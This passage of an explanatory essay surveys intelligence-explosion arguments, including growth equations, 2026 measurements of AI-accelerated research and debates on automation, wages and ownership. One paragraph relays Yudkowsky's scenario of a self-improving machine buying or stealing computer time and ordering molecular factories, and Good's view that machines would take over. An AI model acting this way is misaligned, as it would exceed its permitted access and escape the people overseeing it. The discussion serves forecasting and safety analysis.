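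In his 1962 essay, Good raised some doubts that the famous paragraph leaves out. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This would avoid the need to replace it, but growing larger takes hardware as well as clever design, so the explosion would probably be slower. In an endnote, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would face insurmountable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", much as companies and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations for the limits of human intelligence, such as the size of head a person can carry without becoming top-heavy.

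An editor's note at the end of the essay adds that some scientific problems might take even a very good machine a very long time, and that people might sometimes pick up clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, looks weak today, but the broader point that intelligence alone can't supply missing evidence is still one of the main objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

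In 1965, Good claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, which he assumed would be docile. Barrat connects this claim with the Cold War and with Bletchley Park, where machines had helped to defeat Germany. Good expected the machines to create social problems, but thought they might solve these as well as the ones that "microbes and men" had created.

Good gave a political reason for changing "survival" to "extinction" in 1998. He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he called us lemmings. In 1962 he had expected such rivalry to resolve itself. If America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and presumably decide to join into one. The part of the 1998 note that Barrat quotes contains no new argument about how intelligence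 grows. Good seems to have still believed in the intelligence explosion but lost confidence that anyone would control it.

### Vinge's faster and better minds

Vinge reached the same conclusion by comparing how fast evolution, people and machines can solve problems. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he describes the world as its own simulator, because natural selection can test a change only on living animals. People can run through possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations much faster would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals, and that they would create still more intelligent entities in even less time.

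The comparison makes it plausible that a new way of solving problems can speed up progress enormously, but it doesn't show that the speed-up would repeat. Simulation is also only as good as the simulator's knowledge of the world, and some of that knowledge has to come from slow experiments.

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that is better in kind. A human-like mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Suppose a new computer takes two years to develop, one for design and one for manufacturing and testing. The fast mind would cut the total to just over one year, and making it even faster would gain almost nothing. A mind that is better in kind might also shorten the second year, because it might need fewer tests or find a design that existing factories can produce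 quickly.

Vinge's example of a dog that thinks for a thousand years without reaching a human insight suggests that a faster mind might never produce a better one. But a fast human-like mind would have a much better chance than the dog, because human engineers already improve computers at ordinary speed and no dog has done so.

### What a runaway requires

Suppose the first redesign takes time T, and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The total time is T + rT + r²T + …, which equals T/(1 − r) if r is less than 1. With T = 2 years and r = 1/2, the redesigns take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole infinite series takes four years. With r = 0.9, it takes twenty years. With r = 1, every redesign takes two years and progress continues at a steady pace. If each redesign takes 10% longer than the last, the first twenty take about 115 years and there is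 no runaway.

Even if each redesign is quicker than the last, an unlimited number of them may not fit into a finite time. If the first takes 2 years, the second 2/2, the third 2/3 and so on, then ten redesigns take about 6 years, a hundred about 10 and a thousand about 15. This would be very fast progress, but the total time grows without limit as the number of redesigns increases.

The size of the improvements matters as well. If the first redesign makes the machine 10% more intelligent, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, then an unlimited number of redesigns makes it only about 21% more intelligent, however quickly they come. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "proportionality thesis" to the assumption that rules this out, which is that a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis concerns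 only the size of the gains, so a runaway also needs an assumption about how long each one takes.

No real series would go on forever. With T = 2 years and r = 1/2, the twentieth redesign would take two minutes, hardly long enough to test anything. If no redesign can take less than a month, improvements come monthly after just under four years. That could still leave people far behind, which is all Good had claimed.

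A differential equation makes the same point for continuous growth:

dI/dt = cI^k

Here I is the machine's intelligence, t is time and c is a constant. The exponent k measures how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further improvement. When I rises by 1%, the rate of improvement rises by about k%. If k is below 1, intelligence keeps growing but by a smaller percentage each year. If k is exactly 1, it grows exponentially. If k is above 1, the percentage rises each year, and a machine that starts at I₀ reaches infinite intelligence at time I₀^(1−k)/(c(k − 1)). Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but until it fails it describes runaway growth.

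The following figures start from I = 1 with c = 0.5 per year, so that all three machines are initially improving at a rate of 50% a year:

| k | Type of growth | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slowing in percentage terms | 1.56 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | Runaway | 1.78 | 16 | Infinite |

After a year, the machine heading for infinity is only 14% ahead of the one that is slowing down. Measurements of AI are so noisy that it would be hard for a company to tell which of the two it had.

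If each redesign doubles intelligence, the two formulas are related by r = 2^(1−k), so the four-year example with r = 1/2 corresponds to k = 2.

### Do improvements get harder to find?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) remarked that many people had by then questioned the intelligence explosion that Good called unquestionable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, believed in the explosion but also set out the case for an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. A machine that does an amount of work w to improve itself might therefore gain only log(w). With logarithms to base 10, a million units of work yields an improvement of 6, and reinvesting those 6 units raises it to about 6.000003. In such a world engineers could build an artificial John von Neumann, but it would cost more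 than a person, and a million such machines would accomplish only slightly more than one because earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

Yudkowsky based his reply on human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to find. He admitted that this argument was greatly oversimplified. It is some evidence against a steep barrier just below the human level, but very little evidence about what lies above it.

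He also thought that machines could do more than the history of human technology suggests. People have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms, but a machine could make all of these improvements to itself. In their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon listed a digital mind's advantages over a brain, including that it could take over more hardware, copy itself and edit its own workings. These are good reasons to expect machines to improve faster than people have, but they don't settle whether k is above 1, since a large one-time advantage raises c and may leave k unchanged.

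In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published a well-known version of the objection in *MIT Technology Review*. They described a "complexity brake", in which each further step in understanding a natural system such as the brain requires more specialised knowledge. They argued that better hardware would not bring the Singularity, because the software would need a deep scientific understanding of human thought, which was not growing exponentially. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be that complicated, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. His reply is weaker than it sounds, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand.

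Kurzweil's reply weakened Allen and Greaves's argument less than later developments did, as companies trained very capable AI systems without first working out how people think. But the general idea of the brake doesn't depend on neuroscience. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1% rise in the level of technology speeds up its further improvement by much less than 1% if the amount of research stays the same. Estimates for software are also below 1%. In terms of the equation above, k is below 1, and these industries have kept growing only by doing ever more research.

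An AI that does research adds a second loop. Better algorithms make the AI more capable, and a more capable AI finds further algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues replace k with the sum of the strengths of the two effects. If past discoveries alone gave a value of 0.4, for example, the new loop would have to contribute more than 0.6 to bring the total above 1. Good's conclusion may therefore be true of AI even though it has been false of tractors and computer chips, but finding out requires measuring the second loop.

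### Chips, experiments and other delays

A machine can rewrite its software in minutes, but it has to wait months or years for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate how much delays matter. Its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced, was 1.0006. (Yudkowsky calls this factor k, but it is not the exponent above.) The reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that come out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out almost immediately, had given the same factor on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows that the strength of a feedback loop doesn't determine its speed, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as an argument by analogy.

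He thought a machine could become much more capable through "prompt" improvements, by rewriting its own code or by buying or stealing time on existing computers. By the time these ran out, it would be clever enough to design molecular factories and order the parts by email. This last step assumes that the machine could get new physical technology right with very little trial and error, which is close to what someone who stresses the need for experiments would deny.

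AI research depends heavily on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. If AI makes ideas and code plentiful, the speed of research may instead be limited by how long researchers wait for computers to test them.

Uneven progress could also stop the loop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes with equal computing costs, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the cost of that process to nothing, the total cost only halves. Some processes also have a ceiling. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI research speeds up sharply until the easy improvements run out. A company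 can partly overcome the hardware limit by spending its growing revenue on more chips, but construction and manufacturing limit the speed of this loop.

### One machine or a whole economy?

Good wrote of the first ultraintelligent machine as if a single machine would start the explosion. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this for weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought one project could find a way for its AI to improve itself and then pull far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within days or weeks. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations in different places, which rivals would trade and copy, so that no project would get very far ahead.

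Hanson's best historical example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. He was right about much of what computers would become, yet his team did not take over the computer industry, let alone the world. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough, because a mouse makes its user only slightly better at inventing the next device. The distinction is fair, but Yudkowsky's view could then fit both Engelbart's failure and an intelligence explosion, so the example doesn't test it very well.

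In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky described a version of Hanson's position, which he called "intelligence combustion", and cautioned that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, world economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades, and the first human-level AIs would do only a small part of the world's thinking. As they became cheaper, growth would gradually speed up until the economy doubled every month to every year, and people would have some chance to react. This would also be an explosion compared with ordinary economic growth, so the disagreement is mainly about whether it would happen in one place and how much warning there would be.

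### AI research by AI in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing a good deal of the work of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. But high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents produced, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

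The best evidence on the pace of research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

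Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the company feared it would help other developers go faster. METR also warned that the benchmarks cover easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and individual productivity is different from the pace of a whole company. If AI did 55% of a company's research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would go only twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the company would go only 2.2 times as fast.

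Two years of progress in one year looks like a single step of Good's series with r = 1/2. For a runaway, the next two years' worth would have to take six months and the following two years' worth three months. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since, so it can't show whether the pace is still increasing. The pace can also double for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024, roughly when companies began to introduce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That speed-up probably came more from a new technique than from AI doing research.

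Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether AI can make better use of scarce experiments. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as training a language model or choosing the data for it. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them, with a limit of 40 hours on a single chip. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every three months after that.

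This is the most striking sign of acceleration so far, but it depends on the measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final results, ignoring how quickly the models reached them, they found a doubling every 14.6 months and no acceleration. Good's argument depends on machines getting better as well as quicker, so this measure is at least as relevant to it. They also hid the scoring method on four of the problems, which is closer to real research. The efficiency of the two models they tested then fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance.

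None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained a component new to the scientific literature. People who doubt the explosion could cite this as evidence that AI only tunes and recombines what people have invented. But the human experts' submissions contained no such inventions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

The test also supplied the problems, but a machine designing its successor would have to decide which problems were worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between two proposals at a time for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time. This test used only 92 pairs, and it measured agreement with people's preferences, not how the research turned out.

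Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. They measured AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability, and found that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to continue. Reports from engineers suggested a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold. They think the effect has been growing lately, and they describe the figure as a rough calculation.

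Their 9% figure does not include any improvement in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added it, assuming that progress in large laboratories matches progress on their small problems. The loop then sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, as long as AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and it fails once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Both OpenAI and Anthropic still rely on human researchers to direct the work, so neither company meets the condition of full automation.

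## Work, wages and who owns the machines

A machine can take someone's job if it does the work well enough for less than the worker's wage, even if it isn't clever enough to design its successor. The fear of technological unemployment, a lasting loss of paid work because machines do it more cheaply, is therefore older than the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### Wiener's slaves and Vinge's elite

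Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the starkest early forecast in *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950. He thought an automatic machine was economically a slave. An owner pays to buy and maintain a slave but pays no wage, so a free worker doing the same job can't charge more than the slave costs. Wiener expected competition with machines to cause a depression that would make the 1930s look like a "pleasant joke", in the words of a news report from the time reproduced on the blog Afflictor. He thought this would happen in ten to twenty years, or in under five if there was a war with Russia. According to Time's *Come the Revolution*, he reasoned that the army would take men out of the factories, and that the machines replacing them would be cheap enough for the factories to keep afterwards.

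He didn't think office workers would be any safer than factory workers, since machines could take over simple, repeated judgements in both kinds of work. He made an exception for the corner grocery and the corner garage, because small businesses like these could not afford the equipment and their work was so varied that almost every job would need a new program. Any grocer can now afford a computer, and a language model can follow many different instructions without new programming, though a garage still needs somebody to work on the car.

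Wiener's comparison explains well what happens to pay in a job that a machine can do. It doesn't show that mass unemployment would follow, because displaced workers may find jobs that machines can't do. In 1969, near the end of the twenty years in his forecast, American unemployment was about 3.5%. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a later assessment of the forecast, finds that factory jobs disappeared but overall unemployment rose far less than he expected.

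Wiener also worried about who would control the machines. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union, in a letter now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*. He thought that if he stayed out of the work, it would go to people less friendly to organised labour. He considered giving his ideas to an industrial group with a decent labour policy, but knew of none that was both honest and strong enough to keep control of them.

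In 1962 Good expected low-grade robots to cause unemployment just as the world became overpopulated. More advanced machines would help eliminate disease, so more people would compete for fewer jobs. He proposed asking the machines for political and economic advice. The overpopulation forecast has held up poorly, because birth rates fell and the world's population now grows at less than half the rate of the late 1960s. In the next essay in Good's anthology, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge made the more practical suggestion that being unemployed should pay more than most jobs because it was harder. If it paid enough, he wrote, people would gladly give up half the money to have a job.

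Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that an ever smaller elite was doing the truly productive work. Software for algebra and engineering design had already removed most of the low-level drudgery, and he thought the old predictions of technological unemployment were finally coming true. In his argument, unlike Wiener's, software makes a few skilled people so productive that employers need fewer of the others. But if one engineer can do the work of ten, customers may want ten times as much engineering. American unemployment fell from about 7% in 1993, when Vinge was writing, to 4% in 2000.

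### Moravec's pension

Moravec expected robots to displace people so broadly that sharing out the remaining work would reduce the average working day to almost nothing. He first considered whether people could live by entertaining and serving one another. Today's service workers can buy food and manufactured goods because farmers and factory workers buy services from them. If robots ran the farms and factories, service workers would lose this income, because robots don't buy services. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

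Moravec then pointed out that this picture leaves out the shareholders. They would still receive dividends and could spend them on services, much as feudal lords supported craftsmen and servants. He thought a majority with votes would refuse to live like this for long, and he discussed two ways of spreading the income. One came from James Albus, who led automation research at the US National Bureau of Standards. In the early 1980s, Albus proposed giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. People who squandered their shares could work for others.

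The other was to tax the companies and pay out the money through the social security system. The government would gradually lower the retirement age until retirement began at birth. Moravec called the payment a pension because he was describing the long, comfortable retirement of the whole human race. Elon University records that he gave the same answer in 1995, when an interviewer from *Wired* asked how an economy could flourish if its consumers were penniless. The Futurist (1999) reports that he thought this retirement could begin as early as 2050.

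The basic arithmetic is encouraging. Suppose a country produces $100,000 per person each year, somewhat more than the United States did in 2025. A 20% tax on this output would fund $20,000 a year for each person, or $80,000 for a family of four. If automation doubled output, the same tax rate would fund $40,000 each.

But a tax on companies applies only to their profits. If profits are 15% of output, even a 100% tax would pay each person only $15,000. If machines do nearly all the work and profits have risen to 80% of output, a 25% tax pays for the full $20,000. The scheme therefore becomes easier to afford as wages disappear. The hard period comes earlier, when many people have lost their jobs but most income still goes to those who haven't. Moravec's gradual lowering of the retirement age would help, since paying $20,000 to a quarter of the population costs only 5% of output. But a 45-year-old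 accountant who loses her job when the retirement age is 60 would get nothing.

Tax competition is another difficulty. Moravec expected poorer countries to attract automated industries with lower taxes, since the companies would no longer need a trained population. He thought communities that taxed too heavily would drive companies away and have to lower their rates. If competition cut the tax from 20% of output to 5%, the pension would fall to $5,000.

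Albus's examples of contented idleness were the oil states of the Gulf, where foreign workers did the jobs he had in mind for robots. Oil wealth has worked out much worse elsewhere. Introducing *Our Work Here Is Done*, a collection of essays on robots and the economy, Stian Westlake (2014) of the British innovation charity Nesta notes that countries where a few people own most of the wealth tend to develop bad political institutions. He prefers the examples of Norway, which keeps its oil money in a national fund, and Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend. In both places the public claimed a share of the wealth early, which is an argument for setting up something like Albus's trusts before the machines arrive.

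### When machines raise wages and when they cut them

Moravec assumed that people would have little left to sell once robots could do everything. Hanson tried to reconcile this with two centuries in which machines had mostly raised wages. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from around 2000, argued that machines do two different things to workers. A computer that keeps a shop's accounts takes work from the bookkeeper, so it is a substitute for her. It also lets the shop serve more customers, which makes the sales staff more valuable, so it complements them. Whether wages rise or fall overall depends on how many jobs the machines do:

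1. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs at which they are much better than people.
2. People do all the other jobs, and each of these becomes more valuable as the computers improve. Wages rise with output.
3. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs, starting with those at which people have the smallest advantage.
4. Eventually an employer can fill almost any job with a machine. Nobody will then pay a person more than the machine costs, so wages fall as computers get cheaper.

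Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year, and a machine that does her job equally well also costs $50,000 a year, including power and repairs. The machine's cost halves every year. The table shows the most an employer would pay a person for this job, and for a harder job in which it takes eight machines to match one person.

| Year | One machine matches a person | Eight machines match a person |
|---|---|---|
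| 0 | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| 1 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | $12,500 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $6,250 | $50,000 |
| 4 | $3,125 | $25,000 |

Before year 0 the machine costs more than the worker, so it doesn't affect her pay directly. Her wage may be rising because machines are doing other jobs. After year 0 she has to accept lower pay or leave. If the law sets a minimum wage of $15,000 a year, she loses the job in year 2, because the machine then costs less than her employer can legally pay her.

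The limit applies to the wage for a particular job, so a worker who can move to another job that pays $45,000 loses only $5,000 a year. The harder job in the table protects a $50,000 wage until year 3. To keep that wage for longer, she has to move each year to a job where her advantage over the machine is twice as large as the year before. Even a job where one person does the work of a thousand machines protects her for only about ten years. Hanson noted that wages could keep rising if people could always find new jobs where they had a large enough advantage, but would eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices if that advantage had a limit.

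In Hanson's simplest model, total output Y is

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. The exponents show how much each matters. With Hanson's value of 0.02 for γ, a hundredfold increase in ordinary computers raises output by about 10%. The wage is αY/L, so if people supply all the labour, it rises by the same 10%.

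The result changes when labour, L, includes machines that can do a person's job. Investors then keep building these machines until one more would earn only enough to cover its cost. Labour grows faster than output, so output per unit of labour, Y/L, falls, and wages fall with it. Hanson also considered machines taking over gradually, job by job, and found that the change could still be quick. Under one set of assumptions, the share of job types done by machines rises from 25% to 75% in four years.

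Economic growth, meanwhile, speeds up enormously. In this model the growth rate is

g = (a + αh + γp)/(1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), h is population growth (1.5%) and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35%, which halves their price every two years). Hanson set α at 0.25 and β at 0.5. With γ at 0.02, the economy grows by 4.3% a year. If machines take over all labour, α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27, because computers now do what people did. The growth rate becomes 45%. Output depended on a workforce that grew slowly, and it now depends on machines whose price keeps collapsing.

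People who owned a steady share of the capital in such an economy could be much richer even after their wages collapsed. *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan's summary of a conversation with Hanson, describes a world in which people consume far more than they need to survive while vast numbers of machines earn only their own upkeep. But in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), Hanson wrote that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. Ownership therefore matters more in his model than exactly when wages fall.

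Hanson called his growth estimates conservative, but his model leaves out several things that would slow the change. It assumes that investors can build any machine instantly and that machines never wear out. It also ignores new kinds of jobs, as Hanson acknowledged. Some customers may also insist on being served by a person, perhaps for the status. If such work keeps α at 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with output again.

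### Ford and the missing customers

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, was much less interested in superhuman machines. In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, Ford (2009) argued that most people's jobs are routine enough for fairly narrow software to do, and that many jobs are boring because they don't need the full range of human intelligence. He asked readers to picture the world's consumers as lights moving through a tunnel lined with goods for sale. Nearly every light depends on somebody's wage. If machines permanently replace perhaps half the workers, the lights dim, the shops lose customers and the economy shrinks.

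Moravec had described the same shortage of customers and argued that shareholders could do the buying. Hanson gave Ford much the same answer in a blog exchange. He accepted that extreme inequality might be unjust and politically dangerous, but denied that it would make the economy collapse, because producers could supply what the rich wanted. If labour's share of income falls, capital's share must rise, and the owners of capital can spend it.

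Ford (2009), in *Why I Think Robin Hanson is Wrong*, replied that the change might be too fast for the economy to adjust. He took up Hanson's four-year scenario and imagined unemployment passing 15% and then 20%. Workers who expect to lose their jobs stop paying their mortgages, reasoning that the banks can't evict everybody. Spending falls, so companies automate more jobs or fail. When Hanson responded that disruption need not mean falling production, Ford pointed out that production had fallen in the recession then under way.

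Ford is right about the danger of a rapid transition, since people can lose their wages long before the new owners find a use for their profits. His case for a permanent collapse is weaker. In a comment to another critic, Ford argued that when General Motors buys steel, the steel counts towards national output only once somebody buys the car. This is true of steel, but a new factory or computer counts when a company buys it. Owners can therefore keep demand up by ordering more machines. Buyers spent roughly $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, which is demand of this sort. Ford could fairly answer that investors expect to sell something eventually, but their customers could be a rich minority.

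His remedy was more detailed than Moravec's. He proposed a tax equal to the wages that automation eliminated, which would leave companies their other savings. In his example, a product costs $100 to make, including $40 in ordinary wages. After automation, wages fall to $10 and better technology cuts other expenses by $10, so the total is $60. A special tax of $30, equal to the lost wages, raises the total to $90. The government passes the $30 on to consumers, and the company still has a reason to automate because its costs have fallen by $10.

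Working out which wages a machine has replaced is difficult, especially at a new company that never employed anyone. Ford suggested guidelines based on each industry's past spending on wages, with taxes on consumption providing part of the money. He thought equal payments for doing nothing would discourage people from improving themselves, so the government would instead create "virtual jobs", paying people more for education and for looking after the environment. Ford wanted to preserve the free market, but his plan involved considerable state direction, although people with private incomes could ignore it.

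### How economists reply

Most economists thought Ford had made the "lump of labour" error, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. When machines make a product cheaper, its buyers have money left to spend on other things, and the producers of those things hire more workers. Ford described this process fairly and agreed that it had prevented lasting mass unemployment in the past, but he thought it would stop working once machines could also make most of the other things people buy. The amount of work grows enormously in Hanson's model, so the model doesn't contain this error, but machines do nearly all of the work.

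Another reply is that people find new kinds of work. Westlake cites farm labourers' sons who went into factories and factory workers' daughters who went into services. He also lists people who feared the end of work too early, from the Luddites in the 1810s to the economist Wassily Leontief in the 1970s and the writer Jeremy Rifkin in the 1990s. Their mistakes are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when work will end. But new work helps displaced workers only if they can learn it before machines can. For example, a worker who takes three years to retrain would finish a year after a machine that learned the job in two.

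Comparative advantage is the most general reply. Even if machines are better than people at everything, machine time spent on one job isn't available for another, so it can be profitable to leave people the work at which their disadvantage is smallest. A surgeon who types quickly may still employ a typist for this reason. The argument is a sound reason to expect that people will find something useful to do, but it doesn't show that the work will pay enough to live on. In the example above, an employer might still hire the worker in year 4, for $3,125 a year. The surgeon needs the typist because nobody can make a second surgeon cheaply. Comparative advantage supports wages well while machines are scarce, but much less when an additional machine costs almost nothing. Rising prices for land or energy could make low wages even harder to live on.

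However, *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* shows that full automation can raise wages if human work still adds to what machines produce, even when machines could produce output without it. One simple example is Y = K + √(KL), where Y is output, K is machinery and L is human labour. One worker with 100 units of machinery produces 110 units of output and earns a wage of 5. With 10,000 units, output is 10,100 and the wage is 50. The wage has risen tenfold, but labour's share of output has fallen from 4.5% to 0.5%, and the rest goes to whoever owns the machinery.

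Wages might also fall first and recover later. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund, modelled robots that substitute closely for workers in an economy where only capitalists and skilled workers save. They found that automation increased both growth and inequality. Real wages eventually rose in their main model, but the recovery could take generations. The optimistic economists may therefore be right about the long run, even if higher wages come too late for someone who loses a job at fifty.

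### Jobs and pay in 2026

*Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, treats economic growth, wages and labour's share of income as separate questions. This distinction helps in judging these forecasts, because workers' pay can rise even as a larger share of income goes to owners. A model can also do a job in a test long before employers use it widely.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges rate AI agents' work on real freelance projects as at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

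These results make Hanson's 2016 timetable look far too slow. He had asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they typically told him 5% to 10% of the way to human ability. He concluded that the median field would need another two to four centuries. The index covers only self-contained work that people do on computers, so we can infer little from it about plumbing or nursing. On that work, though, it took agents about a year to go from almost useless to matching professionals on two in five projects.

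An AI's success rate doesn't translate directly into lost jobs, because somebody has to check its work. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, and an AI's attempt is nearly free but costs the client $200 to check. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the AI first costs $1,175 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3% it costs $787, and the client breaks even at 20%. Under these assumptions, almost all of the improvement up to 20% would have had no effect on freelancers, and any effect would have begun during 2026. Employment figures may therefore change little for some time after test scores start to rise quickly.

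The workforce data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found others in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. This roughly fits Wiener's argument about people whose jobs a machine can do, and supports his view that office workers were no safer than factory workers.

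But 5.3% in almost three years is a slow decline, and the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. The Philippine industry association says its companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). Some of the work may simply be moving to cheaper places. Lower-paid workers using AI may also be replacing more expensive ones elsewhere, as Ford expected in 2009.

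The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026) that American workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, the lowest share on record. If the trend holds, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The writers who worried about who would own the machines would have expected a fall like this.

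AI is only one possible cause. Westlake cites the economist Dean Baker, who blamed American inequality on lower taxes for the rich, weaker protection for workers and attacks on unions, all of which began long before chatbots. The measure also counts wear on machinery as income that doesn't go to workers, so a boom in short-lived computer equipment could lower labour's share without making owners richer. Pay can also rise while the share falls. If labour's share falls from 52% to 49.6% while output per worker grows by 10%, average pay rises by about 5%.

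Productivity data offer the least support for the idea that machines are already replacing workers on a large scale. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, close to the average since the Second World War. If companies were producing as much as before with far fewer people, output per hour should be rising much faster. Ford warned that economists who rely on past data would notice the change only when it was well advanced. The delay was a reasonable concern, but his best guess in 2009 was that the trouble was already close, and American unemployment then fell from 10% that autumn to 3.5% by the end of 2019.

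These figures don't distinguish Hanson's prediction from a more optimistic one, because in his model, too, productivity grows at an ordinary rate and wages rise with output until machines can do most jobs. A clearer sign that this change had begun would be wages falling across many occupations while growth climbed far above its usual rate. American output per hour has not yet grown that fast.

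## Displacement by a superior competitor

Some early writers expected worse than poverty from low wages. They thought intelligent machines would replace human beings altogether, much as one species replaces another, an argument that is older than the computer.

### Butler and Turing

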